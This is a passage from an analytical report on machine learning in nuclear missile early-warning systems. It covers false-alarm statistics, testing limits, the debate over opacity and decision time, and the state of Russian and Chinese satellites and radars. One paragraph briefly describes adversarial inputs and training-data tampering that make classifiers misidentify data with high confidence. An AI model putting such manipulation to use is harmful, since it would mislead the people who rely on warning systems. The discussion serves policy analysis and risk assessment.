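This is rational if 1 in 1,000 is right. If frightened leaders have overestimated the danger and the true figure is 1 in a million, the probability of a real attack after the alarm is only about 9%. Horowitz and colleagues describe a Soviet computer program that could encourage this kind of error. The KGB built the program, VRYAN, to track the balance of power with the United States and to warn when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority, and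 the program's output then reinforced that belief.

A crisis can raise f as well as p. Both sides may hold exercises, test missiles and jam each other's equipment. If these activities made false alarms a hundred times more common in the example, the crisis alarm would be as likely to be false as real. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime would make the alarm look far more reliable.

Combining strategic and tactical warning in one model risks counting the same evidence twice. The model might raise its score for a doubtful detection because it has also processed reports of dispersing missiles and angry speeches. If leaders treat that score as independent of those reports and then weigh the reports again themselves, they will overestimate the chance of attack. To avoid this, they would need to see a score based on the sensor reading alone.

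Warnings can also change the situation they are meant to describe. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that a prudent precaution taken after an uncertain warning can provoke reactions that decision-makers must then interpret. If one country disperses its missiles after a false alarm, its rival has better grounds to expect an attack. Each side's estimate of p then depends partly on the other side's false alarms, so a warning system could be accurate about missiles and still make a crisis worse.

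### Training and testing without real attacks

All of these calculations assume that d and f are known. They are difficult to estimate for a machine-learning model because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to record. Sensors have recorded enough test flights and space launches to teach a model what a single plume looks like, but they have never recorded hundreds of missiles rising together while the attacker jams radars and disables satellites. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" for strategic warning. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to respond to a strike it fears.

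Engineers can fill the gap with simulations, but the model then learns the designers' assumptions about the attack. Testing it on simulated attacks as well will not reveal mistakes in those assumptions. Using simulations and statistical tests on their results, Rahman (2025) found that missile defences using AI detected threats faster than traditional ones and had significantly fewer false positives. These findings support the view that learned methods do well when threats resemble the simulated ones, but they cannot establish the false-alarm rate of a working system.

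Running a model on live data gives a better estimate of f, but it takes a long time. After n independent trials without a false alarm, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. The imaginary system would have to run for nearly six years without a false alarm to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, and for about 570 years to show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the level at which a single-sensor alarm becomes as likely to be real as false. Engineers can speed this up by replaying old recordings from many sensors, but the recordings cover only conditions that have already occurred, and neither method can measure d for a mass attack.

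An average false-alarm rate can also mislead, because a system prone to errors from reflections like those of 1983 can have an excellent record over the year and still be unreliable for a few minutes on particular nights. The National Academies distinguish randomness in when false alarms occur from ignorance about how often to expect them. Research can reduce that ignorance, but it can also reveal sources of error nobody had considered, leaving analysts less certain than before.

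When a classifier is given an input unlike its training data, it may still assign that input to a familiar category with a high score. An opponent can exploit this. Horowitz and colleagues explain that manipulated inputs can lead a neural network to misidentify false data with high confidence, and that tampering with the training data can make it learn the wrong thing. In 2019 they knew of partial defences but no solution. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) judged the available defences generally inadequate, and noted that hardening a model against such attacks often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat. AI models have become much more capable since then, but they still lack recordings of a nuclear attack to train on.

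Fixed-rule software also has trouble with new situations. The Soviet system that mistook sunlight for missiles used no machine learning, and Horowitz and colleagues say rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. But fixed rules are predictable, and SIPRI reports that some experts expect governments to keep using them in nuclear roles because a failure would be so serious.

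### Fewer errors, or more convincing ones

Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a split among scholars over how AI affects it. Some fear that machines will escalate a conflict before people can intervene, while others expect more accurate and timely warning to give leaders longer to think. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts parts of both views, saying that AI improves strategic warning but also brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty.

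The optimists' most direct argument is that AI will make fewer mistakes. Hays reports American interest in using it to separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Horowitz and colleagues think more advanced automation could reduce false alarms by helping operators process large amounts of data. Bayes' rule supports this argument, provided that the improvement lowers f and that engineers have measured f under realistic conditions.

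Pessimists answer that people will not be able to tell when the machine is wrong. Neural networks are hard to explain, so Messmer warns that a false positive could have devastating consequences. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that the data behind an alarm are usually vague and incomplete, and that staff will hardly have time to check the machine and "can only believe what the machine delivers". Methods for making models more explainable exist, but SIPRI found in 2024 that they had so far reduced the models' performance.

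A model's opacity is less of a problem if people can check its output another way. An officer does not need to understand a neural network to look at the original infrared image, or to ask, as American officers did in 1979, whether a radar has detected anything. A hard-to-explain model is therefore much more dangerous if its output replaces the raw data than if officers can see both.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI may create "false confidence" in the information leaders rely on, and that small errors could spread through connected systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not blindly follow a machine's advice on the most important decision of their lives.

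This reply is more convincing about advice than about warning. A president can reject a recommendation to launch, but has no personal knowledge of how many missiles are in the air. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical automated chain that runs from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation. A human would still make the decision, as governments have promised, but could base it only on the machine's output. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI shaped the intelligence they receive.

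Too little trust is also dangerous, because operators may ignore a correct warning. How far people defer to machines has to be measured in experiments.

### Whether leaders get more time

Optimists also argue that AI could sort out conflicting signals faster, giving leaders more time to decide. Marsh's thesis discusses Sennott and Crissey's model, in which accidental war begins when a false alarm takes too long to resolve. Marsh objected that they exaggerated the danger by counting routine conferences as false alarms. Their basic idea is still useful for judging what faster analysis would achieve.

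Suppose that officers take two minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, that the times follow an exponential distribution, and that leaders must decide within ten minutes. About 1 false alarm in 150 will still be unresolved at the deadline. If AI halves the average time to one minute, the proportion falls to about 1 in 22,000. But if the government responds by halving the deadline to five minutes, the proportion returns to about 1 in 150, so AI allows an earlier launch but no longer improves safety.

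Pessimists expect something like this to happen. Hays compares the danger of rushed decisions to the 1988 incident in which the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Shanahan accepts that AI could have stabilising uses, including better early warning, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement are likely to outweigh the benefits. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* suggests that AI in conventional forces may also leave less time to decide, and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

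The optimists' best answer is that governments set their own deadlines. Faster analysis does not make a missile arrive sooner, and a government can order its officers to spend the extra minutes checking. Whether it does so depends largely on how much it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries with this fear are more willing to accept risky automation, and these countries also have the strongest reasons to launch early.

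### Fear of a disarming strike

Good warning might reduce that fear. Horowitz and colleagues argue that both sides have less reason to strike first if a surprise attack is likely to be detected. Tools that help leaders follow a rival's military activity could also reassure them that no attack is coming. This benefit depends on avoiding missed attacks as well as false alarms, so a government has a legitimate reason to keep its alarm threshold low.

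Pessimists reply that AI can also help an attacker. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* and Shanahan both warn that, with better sensors, it could locate the submarines on which retaliation depends, and Shanahan adds mobile missile launchers. A country that expected to lose these weapons might be tempted to use them first. Horowitz and colleagues note that an attacker who finds a launcher must also keep track of it until a weapon arrives. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would have to do this for nearly every launcher and submarine at once. But fear of such a strike could grow well before the capability exists, and Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a rival is adding AI to its nuclear command could be destabilising.

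The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on the weapons behind the warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes that getting rid of silo missiles would reduce the risk from false alarms, because nobody would need to launch them on warning. That would hold even if the warning software stayed the same.

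## What can be observed of the Russian and Chinese warning systems

Russia and China keep their error rates secret, but they cannot hide most of their hardware. Amateurs can track satellites, and commercial satellite images show warning radars and missile silos. The hardware determines which regions a warning system watches, for how much of the day, and how soon a detection reaches a command post. Those limits constrain the software, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it on examples.

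### Where the evidence comes from

The Federation of American Scientists publishes regular estimates of the world's nuclear forces. Its researchers combine government statements, media and industry reports, and commercial imagery, and they check each figure against several sources because every kind of source is incomplete (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). Analysts of warning satellites also use launch records, public orbit data and radio signals.

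| Evidence | What it establishes well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch records | How many satellites a country has launched, and when | An official name can hide a satellite's purpose |
| Orbit data | Whether a satellite keeps to its usual position | A planned drift can look like a failure |
| Radio and telescope observations | Whether a satellite transmits and holds steady | No information about whether its sensor works |
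| Commercial imagery | Where radars and silos are, and how far construction has got | Images can be years old, and a finished radar may be switched off |
| Contracts, patents and company reports | Who builds what, and sometimes how a sensor works | Planned equipment may never enter service |
| Russian official statements | That a system exists | Few numbers, and deadlines that slip |
| US government assessments | Timing and readiness, based partly on secret intelligence | Outsiders cannot check them |

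Russian forecasts have been a poor guide to actual launches. RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system* collects official and industry forecasts of ten new warning satellites by 2018, ten by 2022, and a complete network by 2024, but Russia has launched six. Official statements about the current system can be accurate but uninformative. According to Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026), the Defence Ministry announced in October 2026 that the Space Forces were operating "a system for orbital and radar monitoring of missile-threat directions", but did not say how many satellites it had.

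American assessments of nuclear forces have been both too low and too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double over a decade. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) puts it in the low 600s by 2024. Kristensen and colleagues find that the significant rise in Russia's non-strategic nuclear weapons that STRATCOM predicted five years earlier has not happened. They add that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates.

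The Pentagon's figures can also be hard to reconcile with each other. The 2025 edition gives more than 359 Chinese reconnaissance satellites in January 2024 and more than 500 after that year's launches, but lists only 67 launches for the year. The two totals may use different definitions.

Kristensen and colleagues also warn of an echo chamber, in which reports cite one another until a single estimate looks like many. They have more confidence in their estimates for Russia than in those for China, where information is scarce, unreliable or both, but confidence in the Russian estimates is falling. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia has cut off foreign access to several websites that analysts used.

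### Russia's Tundra satellites

Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, belong to a network known as EKS or Kupol ("dome"). Zak's *Russia begins reviving its early-warning satellite system* lists six launches, the first in November 2015 and the latest in November 2022.

Each satellite circles the Earth every 12 hours on a long, narrow orbit. It climbs to about 38,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere, where it moves slowly and can watch the same region for hours, then drops to between 1,400 and 2,000 kilometres on the other side of the planet. Hendrickx explains in *EKS* (early 2021) that each satellite reaches its high point twice a day, once roughly over Greenland and once over Russia's Far East. From above Greenland, it can watch North America and the Atlantic.

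Russia's older Oko satellites watched for missiles against the background of space, whereas its Tundra satellites apparently look down at the Earth. They therefore don't need a precise viewing angle, but they have to detect a missile's plume against sunlit land, sea and cloud, which was a major problem for Soviet satellites. Hendrickx found it impossible to tell how well Tundra satellites do this. If Russia wanted to use machine learning anywhere in its satellite network, detecting plumes against sunlit backgrounds would be an obvious use.

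A network trained for that job would need recordings of real launches, and Russia has some. In December 2019 Deputy Defence Minister Aleksei Krivoruchko announced that, in trials, EKS had detected 64 ballistic missile launches and 136 space launches. Most of the 200 launches were foreign. Outsiders cannot verify these figures, and they do not measure accuracy because Krivoruchko did not say how many launches the satellites had missed or how many detections were false.

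Tundra's camera may limit what any software can do, because a better algorithm can make more of a faint signal but cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. Hendrickx concluded from contracts, a dissertation and company papers that Tundra almost certainly carries an updated version of Irtysh, an infrared telescope that Soviet engineers conceived in the 1980s. The telescope records images with vidicons, a type of video camera tube that solid-state sensors have largely replaced. Kometa, the company in charge of EKS, wrote in a 2016 paper that development of infrared vidicons for detection from space had ended because they were not sensitive enough and had too few pixels.

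Tundra satellites also carry a second instrument that is probably meant to detect nuclear explosions, and they may relay launch orders to Russian forces. If one failed, Russia could therefore lose a communications link as well as a sensor.

Hendrickx thought in 2021 that the network did not yet cover the Pacific, where American missile submarines patrol. Russia planned to add satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, but none of the six launches carried one.

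### How many satellites still work

Podvig estimates on the *Early warning* page of his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that continuous coverage takes about four satellites and reliable detection about ten. The older Oko network shows why. According to the blog's *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (2015), each Oko satellite could see American launches for about six hours a day, so four in turn could cover 24 hours. Reliable detection took more than twice as many, and the full network had nine satellites in elliptical orbits and one in geostationary orbit. Extra satellites prevent a gap when one fails. They also let operators view the same launch site from two angles at once, which makes a false alarm from reflected sunlight less likely.

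Podvig wrote on 28 December 2025, in the blog post *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, that Russia might have only one early-warning satellite left. News outlets repeated the claim, including United24 Media in Kohanets's article *Russia's Space-Based Missile Early-Warning Network May Shrink to One Tundra Satellite*. RussianSpaceWeb also drew on Podvig for its count. All this coverage therefore relied on one analyst's reading of one kind of data.

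Public orbit data show how many orbits each Russian early-warning satellite completes per day. The pull of the Moon and Sun and the bulge of the Earth slowly change an orbit, so operators occasionally fire the satellite's engines to put it back on station. These corrections appear as jumps in the data. Podvig saw that Cosmos-2541 had made its last correction in March 2025 and Cosmos-2563 in July. Only Cosmos-2552 showed no clear sign of failure, and even it had apparently missed a correction due in November.

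After colleagues objected, Podvig partly withdrew the claim on 1 January 2026 in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Oko satellites watched missile fields from a narrow range of angles, so they had to hold precise positions. A Tundra satellite that looks down can drift further and still work, so a missed orbit correction is weaker evidence that it has failed.

Two observers found evidence that the satellites were still functioning. Jonathan McDowell, a space historian, noted that the high points of the four newest satellites' orbits had barely moved in longitude, unlike those of the two oldest. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four had begun drifting west together around September 2025. He suspected a planned move, because four separate breakdowns were unlikely to start at the same time. The satellites were still transmitting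 their usual signals, and telescope observers saw none of the flashes that a tumbling satellite often gives off.

| Satellite | Launched | Podvig's view, March 2025 | Late December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2541 | September 2019 | Working | Apparently failed | May be working |
| Cosmos-2546 | May 2020 | Stopped in late 2024 | Not counted | May be working |
| Cosmos-2552 | November 2021 | Working | Possibly working | May be working |
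| Cosmos-2563 | November 2022 | Working | Apparently failed | May be working |

Cosmos-2546 shows how uncertain this method is. Podvig's *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system*, posted in March 2025, counted the satellite as out of service. According to RussianSpaceWeb, McDowell found that it had drifted out of position but had corrected its orbit in May and again in October 2025. Operators were therefore still controlling it, although it may no longer have been able to provide early warning.

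Podvig found the case for four working satellites fairly convincing, but he still thought that the lack of regular corrections was a bad sign and that the satellites' paths over the ground did not look healthy. He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months. By early December 2026, however, the blog's archive on early warning listed no newer assessment of the satellites and no new launch. The archive has posts on five of the six Tundra launches, so a seventh would probably have appeared there.

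The number of Russian warning satellites working in late 2026 is not publicly known. Evidence from the start of the year suggests that four were active rather than one. But a satellite that transmits and holds steady may still have a broken camera, and nobody outside Russia can test for that. Even with four working satellites, Russia would have no spare.

The satellites are also aging. Hendrickx gives a design life of at least seven and a half years, which Cosmos-2541 will reach in March 2027 and Cosmos-2546 in November 2027. Tilley suggested that controllers may have switched from conventional thrusters to weaker electric engines to save fuel. RussianSpaceWeb notes that this would make particular sense if the controllers expected no replacement satellites soon.

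### Radars and command posts

Russia's ground radars are in much better shape than its satellites. The newest type, Voronezh, is made from standard prefabricated parts, so Russia can build one fairly quickly. Podvig's reference page lists 11 Voronezh radars as operational at eight sites, from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Mishelevka near Lake Baikal. It also lists four older radars, one of them in Belarus. Hendrickx wrote in 2021 that the network covered every direction from which an attack might come, which the Soviet network had not done.

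It is easier to locate these radars in satellite images than to tell whether they work. When Podvig published an updated map in August 2026 (*Russian early-warning radar network in 2026*), his latest Google Earth image of the new radar at Olenegorsk, the site that detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995, was from 2021 and showed a largely finished building. He could not tell whether the older radar there was still running. His reference page lists both radars at Armavir in southern Russia as operational, but he wrote in August that nobody knew whether they had resumed work after an apparently damaging Ukrainian drone strike in 2024.

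Satellite data go to two control centres, one at Serpukhov-15 near Moscow and the other near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. Staff and computers there process the data and pass the results to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow. In 2021 the eastern centre did not appear to be ready for the Tundra satellites, but Podvig now reports that it has received data from them.

### What thin satellite cover does to confirmation

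A country with few satellites often cannot apply dual phenomenology. Podvig argued in 2015 that this matters less to Russia than it would to the United States, because neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever fully relied on the rule. Satellites would add little warning time if American submarines fired from nearby waters, and the Oko satellites in elliptical orbits could not detect such launches at all. Soviet planners therefore prepared to retaliate after a first strike. They arranged for others to give the order if leaders died and built backup communications, including Perimeter. Their second confirmation came from sensors that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

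Russia has also managed without warning satellites before. Its last two Oko satellites failed in the autumn of 2014, and it did not launch the first Tundra until November 2015. Podvig called satellites useful but not crucial.

That judgement depends on Russia waiting for explosions before it retaliates. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" as one condition under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. The condition does not specify how many kinds of sensor must detect the launch. If Russia launched on warning, the missing satellites would matter a great deal.

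Relying on radar without satellites would shorten the warning time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after a satellite could have.

Gaps in satellite coverage would also deprive radar operators of a way to catch false alarms. Suppose a satellite detects 99.9% of real launches in the area it covers. If a radar reports an attack from that area and the satellite detected nothing, the odds that the attack is real fall about a thousandfold. If no satellite was covering the area, the odds do not change. With one working satellite and the coverage pattern of the old Oko network, Russia would lack this check for about 18 hours a day.

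Four satellites would provide the check around the clock, but usually only one would be watching at a time, so there would be no second viewing angle. If sunlight caused a false alarm on that satellite, Russian officers would have to wait for radar data to check it.

Thin coverage also creates a risk of missed attacks. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, a study of the pre-Tundra network, concluded that the network could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. Leaders who know this might take a report of a few missiles less seriously, as Petrov did. They might also worry that the system had detected only part of a larger attack.

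Better software could partly make up for missing satellites by getting more information from the radars, but it could not provide a second kind of sensor.

### China's satellites, radars and silos

Public knowledge of China's warning system depends much more on the American government than public knowledge of Russia's does. In its annual report, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early-warning counterstrike capability, and expected China to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade.

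China's warning satellites, called Huoyan-1, belong to a series officially named Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS), or communications technology test. They fly in geosynchronous orbit, circling the Earth once a day, so each stays over roughly the same region and can watch it continuously. Russia's satellites fly in elliptical orbits, so several must take turns to do the same. The US Department of Defense reports that China probably added two satellites to this part of its system in 2024 and early 2025, both with likely infrared sensors.

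Launch records alone do not show how many warning satellites China has. TJS-3, a satellite in the TJS series, has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft, which suggests a mission other than early warning. Counting every TJS launch as a warning satellite could therefore overestimate the network's size.

China has several large ground-based phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. They can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away. The missiles most closely tied to early launch are in three silo fields. They use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before firing.

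The Pentagon hedges its main findings to different degrees, and press summaries easily lose those qualifiers.

| Finding | The Pentagon's qualifier | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch | "Reportedly" | How often they miss launches or report false ones |
| An alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes | "Reportedly" | How long leaders then take to decide |
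| Radars can corroborate a satellite alert | "Probably" | Whether China requires this before it acts |
| More than 100 silos contain missiles | "Likely" | How quickly crews could fire them on warning |
| China fired several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024 | None | How many, how far apart, and whether a simulated warning came first |

If the timings are right, China's system is about as fast as the American one in Blair's timeline. The Pentagon's wording is unclear about whether the Chinese alert comes three to four minutes after launch or after detection, a difference of up to 90 seconds. Either way, most of an ICBM's half-hour flight would remain for China's leaders to decide whether to retaliate and for its crews to fire.

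The figures apply only to ICBMs, and the Pentagon does not estimate the warning time for missiles launched from submarines. A missile from a submarine in the western Pacific could arrive much sooner, so a system that gives enough warning of an attack from Montana might give very little warning of one from the sea.

The December 2024 firing is the clearest sign that China is practising the last step of an early-warning counterstrike. China fired the missiles from a training centre into the west of the country, and the Pentagon concluded that it can launch several silo missiles quickly. But a country that planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack might also train its crews to fire fast. The test would be much stronger evidence of launch on warning if it had started with a simulated satellite alert, but the Pentagon does not report one.

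Visible equipment may not work. The Pentagon blames corruption in China's military purchasing for faulty equipment, including malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A satellite image can show a closed silo lid but not whether it will open. The Pentagon also reports that in March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, criticised false reports to the commission's leaders. If some of those reports concerned tests of the warning system, China's own leaders may overestimate how well it works.

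### How far to trust the American timings

The 90-second and three-to-four-minute figures have no public, independent confirmation, and later articles that repeat them add no evidence. Erickson (2025), a US Naval War College professor writing in a personal capacity, lists them in *The Pentagon's New China Report* among the disclosures that were either entirely new or had previously lacked reliable sources. Erickson also describes the Pentagon's technical details as exclusive.

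The reported timings are physically plausible, because an ICBM's engines are still burning 90 seconds after launch. They are no faster than those of the older American system, which makes it less likely that they were chosen to exaggerate the Chinese threat. The word "reportedly" suggests that Pentagon analysts were repeating someone else's claim, perhaps a Chinese one, rather than their own measurements.

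By December 2026 the figures were also nearly two years out of date, and the country they describe had been launching new warning satellites. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that much of the 2025 report covers events only up to late 2024 or early 2025, and that it was published unusually late.

### Russian help for China

In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system. The announcement established that the two governments were cooperating, but not whether Russia was supplying radar designs, software, training or advice, or how much of this help China later used.

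There is little evidence since then about how much Russia helped. The Pentagon says Russia and China have a close partnership in space, and reports that in 2024 China publicly reaffirmed its intention to expand it. But when the Pentagon describes the Huoyan-1 satellites and the large radars, it does not credit Russia with any part of them. This is weak evidence that Russian help was small, because technical advice would not show up in an orbit or a satellite image.

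A separate agreement commits the two countries to notify each other of some ballistic missile tests and space launches. Podvig's blog reported on plans for such an exchange in 2010. The agreement could help prevent alarms like the one in 1995, but it covers only some launches and does not require either country to share live warning data.

The risk of error depends partly on what Russia supplied to China. Radar advice would mostly improve China's ability to detect threats. Shared software or simulations could give both systems the same blind spots, so both countries might misread the same unusual event. If they also exchanged warnings, each might take the other's mistake for confirmation. No public evidence shows that they share software or live warnings.

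### What the hardware cannot reveal

Engineers can replace detection software without moving a satellite or altering a radar building, so outsiders could miss the introduction of AI. Podvig's reference page mentions a software upgrade at the Moscow missile-defence system's command centre and its Don-2N radar, which Russia also uses for early warning, but gives no details. The upgrade could have added machine learning, fixed old faults, or done neither.

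Other public evidence suggests automation but not specifically AI. Hendrickx thinks Tundra satellites have enough computing power to process much of their data in orbit. An anonymous Russian defence-industry source told the news agency TASS in 2020 that EKS could predict where warheads would land "in the automatic mode", and a former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, promised a command post that would process satellite data automatically. Software with fixed rules can do all of this, and American computers were predicting impact points decades before modern machine learning.

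Speed is also a poor clue to whether a warning system uses a neural network. If the Chinese timings are correct and both are measured from launch, a command centre receives an alert 90 to 150 seconds after a satellite detects the missile. Computers probably do much of the work in that time, but American alerts take a similar time and do not depend on a neural network.

The Pentagon reports that China is investing in and fielding technologies that include "automated detection and tracking" from satellites in low orbit. This is the closest it comes to describing new Chinese detection software. It presents the technologies as a way to follow American and allied forces. They could contribute to strategic warning, for example by spotting unusual movements of ships or aircraft, but the Pentagon does not link them to the Huoyan-1 satellites or to detecting missile launches.

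Hendrickx identified Tundra's camera from contracts, patents and engineers' publications. A project to put machine learning into a warning system would probably leave a similar record in research papers, tenders and officers' articles. Such documents can show what engineers have tried and what officers want. They would show that a model is running in a command post only if they named the system and described its use there.

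## What Russian officials and military writers say about AI in warning and command

In January 2020 Pavel Laptayev, head of the radar maker RTI, told the Russian state news agency TASS (2020) that his company planned to put machine learning into Russia's missile-warning radars. He said RTI had already tested such systems "at a number of our stations, including those on active duty". No Russian official, manufacturer or military author appears to have publicly claimed that machine learning is in regular use for missile warning.

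### What the radar makers have said

According to Laptayev, machine learning helps a radar work out more quickly what kind of object it has detected and where it is heading. It would also let a radar identify more objects at once. TASS does not quote him on false alarms or error rates.

RTI was still drawing up the upgrade's general plan, which it expected to finish in 2020. Research and development would come next, with a separate design for each station. A few stations still ran on analogue equipment. Whatever RTI had tested was therefore not yet part of a modernised network.

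A test at a station on active duty could mean that the new software processed live data in the background while officers kept using the old system. It could also mean that the results appeared on the officers' screens, where they might have affected a warning. Laptayev did not say which. He was in a position to know, but he was also promoting his own company's upgrade.

He also wanted to connect all the stations to one information system that would pass on the data needed for decisions. That would make it easier to compare radars, but if every station ran the same classifier, they would also share its blind spots.

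In February 2021 Sergei Saprykin, a chief designer in the RTI group, said that the warning radars would get "artificial intelligence elements" but would not start "thinking" on their own, according to TASS's *Russia to boost missile attack warning system's capabilities after upgrade*. In May 2022 Yury Anoshko, who ran Saprykin's institute, NIIDAR, said that the modernisation project was "in the works" and was mainly to prepare the radars for future weapons. TASS's *Russia to upgrade missile attack warning system to track future weapons* reports this without mentioning AI. On the same day, TASS's *Russia developing system with AI elements to monitor Black Sea zone* reported that NIIDAR was developing an AI system to help watch the Black Sea. Anoshko was evidently willing to talk about AI, so its absence from the report on warning radars may mean that the plan to add it had lost priority, though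 it may also mean only that nobody asked him about it.

Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey of Russian writing on the subject, describes how Russia's main missile-warning centre detected a North Korean launch in March 2022. According to the centre's head, Sergei Suchkov, the equipment registered the launch, then officers analysed the missile's flight and decided that the detection was valid. Officers could work this way with or without a neural network supplying part of the analysis.

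### Automation and learning

Russian military writers distinguish *avtomatizatsiya* (automation) from *intellektualizatsiya* (literally "intellectualisation"). Automation covers equipment that carries out set tasks by itself or under remote control. *Intellektualizatsiya* means adding machine learning and related techniques so that the equipment can adapt and improve. For example, a radar that tracks targets with equations of motion is automated, and adding a classifier trained on recorded flights is *intellektualizatsiya*.

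The Russian term for "artificial intelligence" can cover both machine learning and systems that follow hand-written rules. Knowt, a study-notes website, summarizes Shakirov's survey in detail, though it is a second-hand source. According to that summary, a 2009 encyclopedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, already listed expert systems among the forces' uses of AI. Expert systems typically apply rules written by specialists and don't need machine learning.

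Russian officials still use the term "AI" loosely. In January 2026 a Russian naval research official said that the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile used AI to process terrain maps and images of the starry sky, according to TASS's *Burevestnik cruise missile processes large stock of data with AI*. Missiles could compare terrain with stored maps, or navigate by the stars, decades before modern machine learning, so these functions do not require a neural network, though Burevestnik may well contain one.

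Readers who take every claim of automation to mean machine learning will overestimate Russian AI. For example, Moscow's Don-2N radar can automatically track more than 100 complex ballistic targets, according to Knowt, but a system can track that many using fixed rules.

AI's role is also easy to underestimate. Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, says the system that delivers launch orders is automated but not automatic, meaning that it needs human input. This rules out a machine that sends the order by itself, but the person could still be acting on information produced by a neural network. Saprykin's assurance that the radars would not "think" is also compatible with the AI elements he promised in the same interview.

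Shakirov believes the lack of shared terms complicates discussion within countries as well as between them, according to the European Leadership Network, the think tank that published his survey. He recommended that the nuclear powers agree on a glossary.

### What military authors propose

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Russian Academy of Sciences institute in Moscow, writes that AI technologies "are used or planned for use" in areas that include missile warning and the control of nuclear weapons. He also lists logistics and maintenance, so the sentence could be true even if the warning system contained no AI. In Knowt's summary, Stefanovich wants AI to assess the scale and source of an attack and the possible intentions behind it, which is much more ambitious than what Laptayev described.

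Knowt also reports that Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argued that people cannot process the volume of modern radar imagery and that neural networks should process it instead. Anoshko accepted AI for calculations and diagnosing faults in radar stations but wanted people to make any decision based on warning data.

In 2021, a group of Defence Ministry researchers wrote that decisions about using strategic nuclear forces needed support from AI "as a tool for analysing the dynamically changing geopolitical and military situation", with officials making the final choice. Zatsepina (2026) quotes the passage in *Waltzing into uncertainty*. The passage recommends using AI for strategic warning and advice but does not describe an existing system.

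The most detailed proposals in Knowt's summary concern support work. A 2015 model of automated logistics for mobile missile units was projected to shorten the management cycle by a factor of 1.9 and double the likelihood that orders would get through under nuclear attack or jamming. In 2018 researchers proposed a neural network to predict how long missile-system components would last, and first tried it on air-conditioning equipment. A 2021 list of eight possible AI tasks for the missile forces includes communications, security and equipment reliability, but not missile warning. This omission is weak evidence about plans for AI in warning, because the Space Forces, not the missile forces, run the warning system.

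More recent research is closer to early warning, though it deals with a different threat. In *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства* ("Cognitive regional airspace-control systems"), Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues (2025) propose using AI to join radars into a single network for monitoring airspace. They work at a design bureau in Tula, so the idea comes from industry, but the paper describes a concept, not a working network.

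Not everyone in the field is enthusiastic about AI. Nemchenko (2023) called it the media equivalent of Star Wars, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which he regarded as a bluff. He made the comparison in *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* ("Artificial intelligence or machine learning"), a presentation for a centre run by a Moscow diplomatic university and the air-defence maker Almaz-Antey.

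| Statement or paper | Subject | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laptayev, 2020 | Warning radars | Statement of intent, with a claim of tests |
| Saprykin, 2021 | Warning radars | Statement of intent |
| Stefanovich | Warning and nuclear control, among other uses | Unclear whether in use or planned |
| Defence Ministry researchers, 2021 | Advice on using nuclear forces | Recommendation |
| Khomyakov and colleagues, 2025 | Airspace radars | Research paper |
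| First Deputy Prime Minister Manturov, 2025 | Military equipment in general | Claim of fielding |
| Academy of Sciences head Krasnikov, 2026 | Defence against drones | Claim of use |
| Burevestnik interview, 2026 | Cruise missile | Claim of fielding |

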